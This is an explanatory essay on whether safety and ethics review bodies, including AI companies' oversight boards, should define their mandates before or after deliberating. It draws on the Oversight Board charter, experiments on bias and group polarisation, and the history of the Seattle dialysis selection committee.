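# Should safety review bodies define their mandate before or after deliberating together?

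## What a mandate contains and when it can be written

A review body is a committee, board, panel or trust that examines an organisation's decisions for safety or ethics. Hospitals, universities, drug companies and AI developers use them. The organisation under review is the host, and it usually creates the body and pays for it. The body's mandate sets out what it is for and what it may do. Someone has to decide what the mandate says and when to settle it.

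Two AI companies took opposite approaches to writing a review body's rules. Google's DeepMind opened a health division in 2016 and appointed nine outside reviewers without giving them any rules. The members had to make their own, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) recorded in its first annual report. Facebook (now Meta) published a charter for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, in September 2019, and Fortune (2020) reported the first appointments the following May.

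### The parts of a mandate

A mandate has seven parts. A charter sets them out in writing, though a host doesn't have to write one. The examples below come from Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), which covers nearly all seven. Facebook described the charter as the document that "defines the board's mandate" in the accompanying announcement, *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019).

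| Part | What it settles | Example from the Oversight Board's 2019 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the body is for | Protecting free expression through independent decisions on content |
| Scope | Which cases it may take | Disputes in which a user has exhausted Facebook's own appeals, and questions that Facebook refers |
| Powers | What it can make the host do | Order Facebook to allow or remove a post; its policy advice does not bind |
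| Access to information | What it can see | Whatever is "reasonably required" for a decision, within legal and privacy limits |
| Criteria | The tests by which it judges | Consistency with Facebook's content policies and values, with attention to human rights norms |
| Reporting duties | What it must tell, and to whom | Publish each decision with a plain-language explanation |
| Rules for change and ending | Who can rewrite the mandate or close the body | Amendment needs a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board, and Facebook's agreement; no article deals with closure |

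Criteria are the substantive tests that members apply to a case, such as whether a post breaks a policy or whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. They are easy to confuse with powers, such as the right to block a release, and procedures, such as a quorum. A host can define the powers in detail without explaining to members what counts as too dangerous.

Mandates also vary widely in how much access they grant. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for bringing established risk management into AI companies, describes an audit function with a mandate to investigate any process in the organisation. The Oversight Board gets access to what is "reasonably required", but its charter does not specify who decides what is reasonable.

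### Three moments

Each part of a mandate can be set at one of three times. In a fixed charter, the host writes it before the members first meet. In a member-written charter, the members agree on it after they meet but before they judge their first case. In an emergent mandate, the members work it out through the cases they handle, so the rule exists only once there are decisions to infer it from.

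These labels fit individual parts of a mandate better than whole bodies. Facebook fixed the Oversight Board's powers in advance and ruled out any that the charter did not list. It left the operating procedures to bylaws that the members would adopt. The board's criteria are partly emergent, because earlier decisions have "precedential value" for later ones. Just Security's *Evaluating Facebook's New Oversight Board for Content Moderation* described the charter at the time as an outline that the board would fill in once it had members and began to decide cases.

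The mandate of DeepMind's panel was also set partly in advance and partly later, despite the panel's reputation for openness. The company chose the members and fixed one duty, an annual report. The panel set out 12 principles for judging the company only in its second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), after a period of what it called "purely reactive work".

A mandate written at any of the three moments can be changed later. A body that has heard cases for years can still review its own rules, as the University of Oxford did with its ethics governance for AI research. *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) describes the workshop of internal and external experts that formed part of that review.

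Comparisons between bodies are complicated because the timing and authorship of a charter are usually linked. Members cannot write a charter before they meet, so the host or a lawmaker nearly always writes one that is fixed in advance. If bodies with fixed charters turn out badly, the cause might be the early date or the author. Public consultation weakens the link a little. Facebook collected comments from many countries before it published its charter, but the company still decided what went in.

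### What the host cannot leave to the members

Some parts of a mandate cannot wait, whatever the host would prefer. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) sorted the choices an AI company faces in setting up such a board under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The headings are not about timing, but some of the choices under them can stay open much longer than others.

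A board's legal structure has to be decided early. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. The contract can make the board's decisions binding, although Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores them is contractual liability. An internal board consists of employees. It gets information more easily, but senior management can disband it at will, and its members cannot make it external without the company's consent. Either kind of board can ask for a budget or documents but cannot grant itself either. Someone also has to appoint the first members. Schuett and colleagues think a special formation committee will often be the right choice for that, and they expect a board to be more independent if it fills later vacancies itself.

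The board's responsibilities, which they define as its purpose, rights and duties, can stay undecided for longer. They list six possible roles. A board could advise the company's directors, review new models and papers before release, help assess particular risks, or check how well the company manages risk in general. It could also interpret the company's ethics principles or act as a contact for whistleblowers.

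The host needs to make at least a rough choice among these before it recruits anyone, because a board that protects whistleblowers needs different people and information from one that vets model releases. A rough choice is enough for recruiting, and the members could draft the details.

The host has the most freedom over when to write the decision-making procedures, because a new board can set its own voting rules, quorum and calendar. Schuett and colleagues warn against treating these as formalities, because too high a quorum or majority biases a board towards inaction, and a board that can hold special meetings only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. So a host that writes the procedures early can weaken a board without changing its stated powers. Making the board's decisions binding on the company, however, requires the company's agreement whenever it is done.

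Schuett and colleagues do not give criteria their own heading. They address them indirectly, through the role of interpreting ethics principles, which a board could do "in the abstract" or "in concrete cases". That distinction is very close to the one between a member-written charter and an emergent mandate, but they do not treat it as a question of timing. They treat the design choices as the company's to make when it sets up the board, and observe that a charter or bylaws typically specify the board's responsibilities. They never compare a charter written before the members' first meeting with one written after it. Their evidence could not settle which is better anyway, since it consists of examples from about half a dozen boards and reasoned expectations about each option.

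Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, urge companies to work out in advance how to constitute a review board, how it should function and how it will relate to the parent organisation. They cite a 2019 Google advisory council that lasted eight days and had no clear remit or reporting line. One short-lived council is weak evidence for a general rule, and two of the three authors work for BCG, a consultancy whose past or present clients include some of the companies they mention. They would still leave many of the criteria to the board's members, who would develop the guidelines on AI risk.

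Later proposals also tend to have documents ready when the body starts work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI systems that companies use internally, recommends that a company write a safety policy, a usage policy and an oversight framework, and set up an oversight board to work with these documents. It also cautions that the value of an external board depends on who can disband it or overrule its decisions.

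Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) go further on criteria in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want committees to have a veto over military and other abusive uses of AI research, but only when a case crosses "predefined thresholds", such as a credible prospect of military integration. They also want the communities most exposed to these uses to help design the arrangements and to hold binding votes. The thresholds would then be set early but not by the host alone, which is unusual. Their supporting model does not test this idea. In it, *n* actors share responsibility equally and coordinate with probability α at each link, so the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n, or about 13% at their default values of six actors and α = 0.95. They assume that a veto raises this share to 100%, and the model has no term for when the thresholds are written.

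AI companies offer few cases to learn from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 developers and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. Ten scored zero on whether they had a further oversight body outside the board. Most review bodies with long records are in medicine and corporate governance.

### Signs of capture, drift and accountability

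A review body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. The economist George Stigler, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. A single friendly decision or an honest mistake that suits the industry does not meet that test.

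The idea of capture needs some adjustment before it fits a company's own review body. The host founded the body and often picked its members, so by Stigler's standard nearly all such bodies start out captured, and the term no longer distinguishes one from another. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests identifying the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. A review body's charter is the closest equivalent, though an imperfect one. If a body has no written criteria, there is nothing to measure its decisions against, and an emergent mandate may look less captured than it is. A host can also write its own interests into a fixed charter, so members can follow the text faithfully and still serve the host.

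With those limits, the observable sign of capture is a run of decisions that favour the host where the mandate supported the opposite outcome. Host control over appointments, money or information is also worth recording, but it shows only that a body was exposed to capture. Proof of capture will be rare. Carpenter and Moss (2014) report in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that, after several generations of research, scholars still have substantial difficulty demonstrating capture even in public agencies. A company panel may leave only a handful of decisions to examine.

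Drift is a gradual change in what a review body does, without an open decision to change its mandate. It can widen or narrow the body's work. The sign of drift is a gap between the written mandate and the cases the body actually handles, with no amendment or announcement to explain it. If there was never a written mandate, the body's early practice has to serve as the baseline. A change written into the mandate is not drift. For example, the Oversight Board's 2019 charter required it to accept any urgent case that Facebook sent for expedited review, but a later version lets the co-chairs decide whether to take such cases (Oversight Board, 2023).

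Shrinking is harder to spot, because a body can keep its name and its web page while it loses its influence. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, studied this pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and described five ways it happens: reviewers lose the capacity to challenge decisions, faster launches leave them less time, commercial priorities push their concerns aside, responsibility spreads over so many departments that nobody clearly holds it, and the body stays publicly visible after losing real authority. Outsiders have some chance of checking what powers and how much time the reviewers had, but much less chance of checking priorities. Frimpong worked from public documents and reports, which can show that a pattern recurs but not what caused it. The host company can also change. Schuett and colleagues use the term "mission drift" for a company whose new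 investors gradually pull it towards profit, and a review body in such a company may find that its mandate no longer matches its work.

Accountability means that someone outside a review body can learn what it decided, compare the decision with a known duty, and impose a consequence. This requires a published decision or report, a written duty, and a person or office on record as able to act on the comparison. *What is an AI ethics board*, a note by the law firm CMS, sets a lower standard. It recommends that an ethics board answer to another body that can challenge it, and suggests that DeepMind's panel was arguably accountable to the public because it published annual reports. Annual reports let the public learn what a panel concluded, but they give the public little power to act on it.

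The power to impose a consequence can also lead to capture, since whoever can dismiss the members can pressure them. The Oversight Board's charter addresses this by allowing the trustees to remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member decided a case.

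## Arguments and experiments on setting rules before judging cases

The case for writing a review body's rules first is that people bend their criteria towards the outcome they already want, that a host can shrink a role nobody has defined, and that outsiders cannot hold a body to a duty nobody wrote down. The case for letting the members deliberate first is that whoever writes a charter early cannot foresee the cases, that the host will be the one writing it, and that members keep better to rules they made themselves. Experiments bear on some of these claims, but all of them used students or other volunteers rather than a working review body.

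### Bending criteria to fit a favourite

Suppose a committee has to decide whether a company may release a product that most of the members already like. If they have not said beforehand what would count as unsafe, they can look at the test results and conclude that the tests the product passed are the ones that matter. They can do this without lying or misreading a result, and they may not notice they are doing it.

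Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, looked for this effect in hiring. In one of their three experiments, participants judged applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were better educated, and the researchers varied the applicant's gender. Participants rated a credential as more important to the job when a man had it, but they did not think that the men had stronger credentials than women with the same file. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the criteria shifted in favour of women.

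The researchers then had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared in that group. This is the most direct experimental support for writing criteria first. Clinical trial monitors use similar reasoning when they agree on statistical stopping rules before seeing any results.

The commitment worked when the participants chose their criteria early and without knowing whom the criteria would help. Writing early is much less useful without that ignorance. A host that writes a charter in March for a product it plans to launch in June already knows roughly which tests the product will pass. It can choose criteria that favor the product, and those criteria will then have the authority of a founding document. This is the best objection to the first claim, and it also applies to members who write their charter when they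 already know their first case.

The evidence is also fairly thin. The 2005 finding about commitment comes from a single experiment, and other findings on gender bias in hiring tasks have been inconsistent. Moss-Racusin and colleagues reported in 2012 that people hiring for a science job favoured men. *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing* describes several replications of that study, which failed to reproduce the original finding and instead found a bias against men. The replications did not involve committing to criteria, so they neither support nor undermine the 2005 result, but they do make it risky to assume that any particular group will be the favourite. The argument for setting rules first can still hold, since it only requires judges to have some favourite, and people who review a company's products at the company's invitation will often have one.

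Participants in the hiring experiments had nothing at stake and would never meet the applicants. Members of a review body talk to each other, usually keep minutes, and deal with the same host repeatedly. A colleague might catch a member who quietly changes the test. But if the whole committee has the same favourite, members could just as easily help each other find better excuses.

Criteria that look fair on paper may also not produce fair decisions. Castilla and Benard (2010) start from an old idea in organisational research, that organisations adopt formal practices partly for symbolic reasons, so the practices don't always achieve their purpose. In three experiments, they asked 445 people with managerial experience to recommend bonuses and other outcomes for employees. When the company's stated values stressed merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman,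 so the written commitment to fairness seems to have made their decisions less fair.

The two sets of findings are less contradictory than they appear, because Uhlmann and Cohen had people commit to what the job required, while Castilla and Benard gave people a general value and left them to apply it. If both results hold for review bodies, a charter that commits members to "responsible innovation" protects them very little from their own preferences and could make them complacent. A charter that requires a particular test, with a pass mark, would protect them better.

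### Undefined roles and unwritten duties

The second argument for setting rules first is that they limit the host's power over the review body. A host that has never defined the body's role can narrow it without appearing to break a promise. It can send the body fewer cases, send them later, or describe a decision as technical and outside the body's concern. Members may object, but without a written role they can't say exactly what the body has lost, which makes it easier for the host to hollow it out in the way Frimpong described.

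A host can also limit a defined role by writing a narrow definition at the start, as Facebook did when it restricted the Oversight Board to listed powers. Without a charter, members might have claimed other powers and kept them. A vague mandate can therefore be an advantage for a body whose members are well known and whose host wants to avoid a public dispute.

The size of this advantage depends on the members' bargaining power, which is usually greatest in the first months, when resignations would embarrass the host most. After that, the host has less to fear and the vagueness starts to favour it. A written role has a different benefit, because the host generally can't shrink it without making an amendment, which leaves a record.

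The third claim is that accountability depends on a known duty. If nobody wrote the duty down, the host can always tell a journalist or regulator that the body did its job as the host understood it.

Lawyers might answer that courts often hold people to unwritten duties. Drivers must take reasonable care even though no statute describes every careless act, and judges have built up the meaning of "reasonable" from cases. A review body that publishes its decisions with reasons could build up a duty in the same way, and outsiders could compare each new decision with earlier ones. This is a good answer for a body that hears many cases and publishes them, but a poor one for a company panel that hears four a year in private. Most review bodies also have no equivalent of a higher court that can rule on appeal that the first decision was wrong.

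Even where the claim holds, it doesn't show that the host should write the duty before the members meet. Outsiders need a duty that was written before the decision they want to criticise. A charter written by the members would serve outsiders just as well, provided the members finish it before their first case and publish it.

### What it costs to write a rule early

The opposing claim is that nobody can write good rules for cases they have not seen. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, offers a way to think about when that matters. It distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule gets its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver was going too fast for the conditions.

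Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because someone has to research the right answer for a whole class of cases. Standards usually take more work to use, because people have to predict how a court will judge their conduct, and the court has to work out an answer each time. Settling a question in advance is therefore worthwhile if it comes up often, but the research may be wasted if it hardly ever does.

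Suppose a review body needs 100 days of work to write a rule and 2 days to apply it in each case, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 8 days per case. The rule takes 90 more days to write but saves 6 days per case, so the totals are equal after 90/6 = 15 cases. From the sixteenth case on, the rule takes less work overall.

Now suppose the rule was written too early and fits the cases badly. It sometimes forbids harmless things and permits harmful ones, and these errors cost an average of 3 per case. The rule now costs 100 + 5*n* and saves only 3 per case, so the break-even point doubles to 30 cases. If the errors cost 6 or more per case, the rule never breaks even.

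With an emergent mandate, a standard can become easier to apply as decisions become precedents and members begin to follow a rule built from their own cases. Suppose they reach that point after ten cases at 8 units each, and each later case takes 2. Their total after *n* cases is 10 + 80 + 2(*n* − 10), or 70 + 2*n*, which is always less than the 100 + 2*n* for a good rule written at the start. With these numbers, learning from cases takes fewer units whenever the practice settles in fewer than 15 cases.

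| Cases heard | Good early rule | Early rule with errors | Standard that never settles | Standard that settles after 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 125 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 130 | 175 | 130 | 100 |
| 30 | 160 | 250 | 250 | 130 |
| 60 | 220 | 400 | 490 | 190 |

The last column's apparently strong support for deliberating first depends on the assumption that the members will settle on something. A body with no duty to publish reasons or follow its own decisions could stay at 8 units forever. The column also leaves out errors in the first ten cases, when the members know least. A body can accept such errors as it learns if the worst of them is an unfair decision about one social media post. But if the worst error is the release of a dangerous system, the average per case is misleading, since a single mistake could outweigh everything else in the table.

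The number of cases is also a problem for the other side. A committee that reviews only a company's major releases might hear five cases a year. With the figures above, a good early rule would take three years to make up for the effort of writing it, and a flawed one would take six. AI systems change a lot in six years, so the company would probably have had to repeat that effort by then to rewrite the rule.

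Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. For a review body, those people are the host's own engineers and managers. If they know that the body will refuse any model that fails a certain test, they can design for the test. If the body decides its criteria only at the end of a project, the host will already have spent the money, and the members will be under pressure to approve the model, which makes a veto hard for any committee to sustain.

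The claim about foresight applies to only part of a mandate. Drafters need to foresee cases to write detailed criteria, but they need little foresight to write that members may see all safety test results or that the host must answer a recommendation within a month. Kaplow separates the timing of a law from its complexity, which is useful here because an early rule can be simple. A host can settle access and powers early and leave the criteria for later, though it may be tempted to cite uncertainty about future cases as a reason to postpone the whole mandate.

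Kaplow's framework also assumes a lawmaker who wants to minimise the total cost to everyone. A host does not bear all the costs of a bad decision. It might prefer the standard because it knows more about its own products than the members do, which gives it an advantage in arguing each case, or it might prefer a rule whose errors happen to favour its launches.

### Agreement without shared reasons

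Besides cost, another reason to start with cases is that members may be able to agree on them when they could never agree on a charter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. According to Sunstein, when they disagree about something abstract, they try to agree on something more particular.

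Suppose a company wants its review body to approve a tool that copies people's voices. One member is worried about fraud, another thinks people own their voices much as they own their faces, and a third wants to protect the company from lawsuits. If they had to define the review body's purpose first, they might argue for months. If they start with the tool, all three can agree that the company shouldn't release it until it can check that the speaker has consented. They can give that as their reason without settling their underlying disagreement.

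The idea predates Sunstein, whose lectures on *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends", and that thoughtful people agree about these far more than their quarrels over the great questions would suggest. Sunstein sees deciding cases without settling ultimate standards as a source of social stability and a way to show respect, since nobody has to declare a colleague's deepest beliefs wrong. The commission behind the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects, is a common example of a group that judged particular cases before agreeing on principles.

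For a review body, the problem arises in the next case. Suppose the company now wants to copy dead actors' voices for films, with their families' permission. The member who was worried about fraud sees no problem, but the member who thinks people own their voices isn't sure a family can consent for someone else. The earlier decision gives them little help because they never settled which of their reasons it rested on. Neither the company nor the public could have predicted what they would do. A court can manage despite this because it has a long line of earlier decisions and a professional culture in which judges learn which similarities count, but a new panel has neither.

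Narrow agreements can also hide capture, because a series of decisions that favour the host can look like unrelated judgements about particular facts.

Sunstein's work also gives some support to defining a mandate first. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds of agreement. People can agree on particular practices while disagreeing about principles, or agree on an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases. Sunstein considers agreements on abstract phrases crucial to making constitutions, and agreements on particulars crucial to living under them.

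A host that publishes a charter of general values before it recruits anyone is relying on this kind of abstract agreement. This makes recruitment easier, because people with very different views can all endorse "safety". But it postpones their disagreement until the first hard case and gives them little guidance for resolving it. If the charter's criteria are vague enough, a fixed charter and an emergent mandate may be closer in practice than they look, because under both, members decide most of what counts as unsafe when a case arrives.

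### Whether members should write their own rules

The second argument for deliberating first is that if the mandate is written early, the host company will write it in its own interest. That is mostly right, but waiting doesn't remove the host's influence, because the host usually still chooses the members. Members picked for being agreeable will write a mandate that suits the host, and it will look more independent than one written by the company's lawyers. The objection is to the host writing the mandate, so having a legislature or another outside party write it could address the problem without any delay.

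The third claim is that members follow rules more closely when they wrote them themselves. This seems intuitive, and the nearest evidence comes from research on team charters, documents in which team members agree how they will work together.

Mathieu and Rapp (2009), in *Laying the Foundation for Successful Team Performance Trajectories*, followed 32 teams of MBA students who competed in a business simulation. They separately assessed the quality of each team's charter and its performance strategy (its plan for the task itself), then modelled how each team's results changed over time. Teams with good strategies did better than teams with poor ones. The teams that performed best and kept it up had both a good strategy and a good charter.

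That interaction may be relevant to review bodies. A charter in this sense mostly sets procedure, such as who does what, how meetings run, and what members expect of each other. The strategy is closer to criteria because it concerns the substance of the work. If the analogy holds, a committee that spends its first meetings on quorums and voting rules, and never discusses what would make it say no, has done only half of the preparation.

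Courtright, McCormick and colleagues (2017), in *Quality Charters or Quality Members?*, studied a much larger sample of 239 undergraduate project teams to try to explain why charters help. They proposed that writing a good charter is a structured exercise that builds task cohesion, meaning a shared commitment to the work, which then improves performance. Their results supported this, but charter quality mattered mainly in teams whose members were low in conscientiousness. Teams of careful, reliable people developed commitment to the task without a good charter.

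This partly supports the earlier study, since charter quality was again linked to performance in a different and larger set of teams. Courtright and colleagues were testing a different explanation, however, so it is not a direct replication. Both studies also compared better charters with worse ones. Capable teams may both write better charters and perform better at the task, in which case charter quality would explain less of the difference in performance than the link suggests.

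More importantly, neither comparison was between rules a team wrote and rules it was given, so neither tests the claim about ownership. The team studies support preparing before the work begins, but a fixed charter could provide that preparation as well as one written by members.

Student teams are also very different from review bodies. They last for a term, their members share a goal, and a simulation or a teacher scores their work. Nobody scores a review body, and its members may be doing their job best when they delay a profitable launch and annoy everyone at the host organization. Cohesion helps a team finish a project, but it might make a reviewer less willing to be the only person who objects.

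The members who write a charter leave after a few years, and their successors inherit rules they did not write. If people do keep better to their own rules, a member-written charter will have its greatest effect on the first members and much less on later ones. Each new group could write its own charter, but outsiders would then lose the stable duty against which they were supposed to judge the body.

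### What discussion does to a group

Deliberating first assumes that discussion improves the members' judgement, or at least does not harm it. Research on group polarisation gives some reason to doubt this. A group polarises, in this sense, when its members move further in the direction they were already leaning. This differs from a society splitting into two camps, though it may contribute to that.

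For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate small groups. After the discussions, liberals were more liberal on all three issues than before, and conservatives were more conservative.

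A later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), adds that discussion reduced the range of opinion inside the groups, and that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike. The change in anonymous statements means that participants were not simply going along with the group in public. But the article appears to describe the same two exercises in Colorado, so it should not count as a replication.

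If a host recruits people who broadly like its work, and they spend a few months discussing what the review body is for, they could write a charter that is friendlier to the host than the average member was at the start, and have fewer doubts about it. A body recruited entirely from the host's critics could move just as far the other way.

But Schkade and colleagues chose to study groups of like-minded people, and other researchers have found that people in mixed groups can move away from their starting positions. James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups and questions experts. In one example reported by Colorado Politics (2026), support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%.

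One striking example doesn't settle much, but there is a larger analysis. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, pooled 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured polarisation as

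*P* = (average after − average before) × *S*

where *S* is +1 if the group's average began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. A positive *P* means that the group moved towards the extreme it was already nearer to, and a negative *P* means that it moved back towards the middle or past it.

*P* was positive in about 45% of cases, whereas it should be clearly positive in most if polarisation were a general law of discussion. The average was −0.022, a very slight move towards moderation. That is a little less than the shift in a group of 20 if five people each moved a tenth of the scale. Opinions within the groups became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. The researchers also checked whether groups moved towards the initial views of men, richer people or better-educated people, which happened slightly less than half the time. These group effects were small even though the average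 individual moved by about a fifth of the scale, in one direction or the other.

Fishkin co-wrote the paper and has a stake in the method. But Sunstein (2000), the main critic of group deliberation, had accepted long before the paper that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue.

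The effect of discussion therefore depends on how it is organised, and the encouraging results from deliberative polls apply less well to a review body. Luskin and colleagues suggest three features that probably protect their groups. Participants don't have to reach a collective decision. The organisers discourage them from announcing which side they are on and don't allow a show of hands. The organisers also select participants and assign them to groups at random, so that each group contains a wide range of views. The researchers admit that there is not yet much systematic evidence on each feature's separate effect.

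A review body has almost none of these. It exists to reach decisions, it usually votes, and the host or the existing members choose who joins. In those respects it is closer to the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs. A host can make it somewhat more like the deliberative polls by recruiting people who disagree with each other.

A fixed charter might not help either. Members still have to discuss the cases, and they can polarise over what "unacceptable risk" means as easily as over what their charter should contain. A precise early rule limits how far they can move, but Schkade and colleagues did not test this because their groups had no rules to apply. At any stage, a body can borrow parts of the polling method by having members write down their views privately before they talk, and by having someone other than the host prepare briefing papers that include the case against the host's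 proposal.

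## Hospital committees: the Seattle dialysis panel and its successors

One of the first hospital committees to write its own criteria met in Seattle in the summer of 1961. Its seven members chose which patients with failing kidneys would get long-term dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, had made long-term treatment possible the year before with a plastic tube that stayed in the patient's arm. Doctors no longer had to cut open an artery and a vein for every session, and patients who would have died within weeks could now live for years. But *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010), a history of how dialysis changed health law, reports that the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients.

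The doctors proposed a lay committee in a grant application, and the trustees of the local medical society appointed its members: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They served anonymously and without pay.

### What the Seattle members were told and what they decided

Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's first year in Life magazine, with the members' help. Two kidney specialists briefed the first meeting. They promised that members would never have to make medical decisions, because a board of doctors would first screen out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. They also suggested rejecting anyone over 45, since older patients were likely to develop other serious illnesses, and children, because the treatment might terrify them and each child accepted could mean turning away a parent. One of the doctors later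 said that beyond that, "there were no guidelines, they were on their own".

The members spent six months on their bylaws. They decided not to learn the patients' names, and they listed the factors they would weigh, including age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. They limited treatment to residents of Washington state, reasoning that state taxes had helped pay for the research. One member admitted that this limit "was arbitrary too," but said "we had to start somewhere!"

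The members wrote this charter themselves, and the parts of it that were real rules worked. The lawyer recalled that the residence rule eliminated the first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. Members had adopted the rule without knowing whom it would exclude, the same condition under which committing to criteria worked in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment.

The list of factors was much less useful. It didn't settle whether wealth counted for or against a patient, or how many children outweighed a university degree. The members had written down which factors they would consider and left the tests for weighing them to be worked out case by case. The lawyer thought this was sensible. He said the committee was so new that trying to anticipate its problems would only be "borrowing trouble".

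### Choosing two patients out of five

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories, so the exact words are unreliable, but all seven contributed to the account. The committee had two places to fill and five candidates: a housewife from Walla Walla, a chemist, an accountant, a small businessman with three children, and an aircraft worker with six children.

The housewife from Walla Walla would have had to move her family to Seattle, which her husband could not afford. One member favoured the chemist and the accountant because they had the best education. The banker replied, in Sanford's summary, that those two had provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden society. The surgeon saw the businessman's church work as a sign of character, which might help him bear the treatment. The lawyer pointed out that the same character would also help him bear a lingering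 death. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half they chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

Almost every fact about a patient could count for or against him. A good education made a man more useful to society, but the savings that came with it made it easier to let him die. Members also had different aims. The lawyer believed in principle that a person's contribution to society should decide the matter. The labour leader cared about willpower and said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him. The minister tended to favour patients with younger children. They could still agree on particular patients, as Sunstein would predict, but a doctor with a new patient had little way of knowing what they would decide. Alexander advised future candidates to have many children,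 throw away their money, and fall ill when few others were competing for a place.

The state official complained that the committee's information came from each patient's own doctor, who knew that a frank answer might get the patient turned down. Members had started judging cases before settling how to gather information about them, and only later agreed to employ a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist.

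### Social worth and the end of selection

David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a law review article, which Sanford dates to 1967 and others to 1968. They called its method an "ethical muddle, and worse". They thought the members measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system" that left little hope for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Drawing on the Life article and a similar one in Redbook, they criticized the reasons members gave but didn't establish how often those reasons decided a case.

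The minister, John Darrah, largely accepted the point thirty years later. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Questions of Life and Death*) that members were never conscious of such biases, but that given the committee's makeup, "of course we would tend in that direction". According to the newspaper, doctors and ethicists later found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of being selected.

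The committee may have excluded fewer people than its reputation suggests. In the University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, the kidney specialist Christopher Blagg estimates that the committee considered 80 medically suitable patients between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60 of them. Before the committee considered anyone, doctors had removed patients with complications such as diabetes, and Sanford cites a 1965 television documentary in which patients were expected to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. People debating the committee's criteria can easily overlook these earlier filters, which its members did not control.

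Darrah also described the one time a patient appeared in person. In 1963 an Asian-American man whom the committee had rejected for being over the age limit came to a meeting with his lawyer. The committee had kept to the limit when it knew candidates only by file number, but the members were so shaken that they bent the rule and accepted him. One exception doesn't amount to drift, but it is weak evidence against the idea that people keep better to rules they adopted themselves.

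There is no sign that the committee made a run of decisions for the doctors' benefit, though it was heavily exposed to capture by them. The doctors had proposed the committee, suggested its first rules, supplied its information and sat in on its meetings. Several members thought its job was to protect the doctors, and the banker described its function as taking "the pressure off the doctors". When the lawyer asked what they should do if someone very rich offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place, his colleagues would not consider special treatment, though the centre badly needed money.

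Accountability was weaker. The members kept their names secret and would not disclose how many patients they had considered. Outsiders learned how they reasoned only because the members agreed to talk to a journalist.

That publicity helped to end the committee's work. Seattle residents raised money for more machines, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to patients with kidney failure. Sanford credits the public controversy over access with inspiring the extension. Rettig (1977), in *End-Stage Renal Disease and the "Cost" of Medical Technology*, reviews the high costs that followed. Because the shortage had ended, nobody had to repair the committee's criteria.

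### Ethics committees after Quinlan

The next push for hospital committees came from the New Jersey Supreme Court's 1976 decision *In Re Quinlan*. Karen Ann Quinlan was 22 and in a coma, and her father wanted the authority to have her breathing machine turned off. According to the summary in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, the court required her doctors first to conclude that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a conscious, thinking state, and then to consult the hospital's ethics committee. If the committee agreed with the prognosis, the doctors could withdraw life support and nobody involved would face civil or criminal liability.

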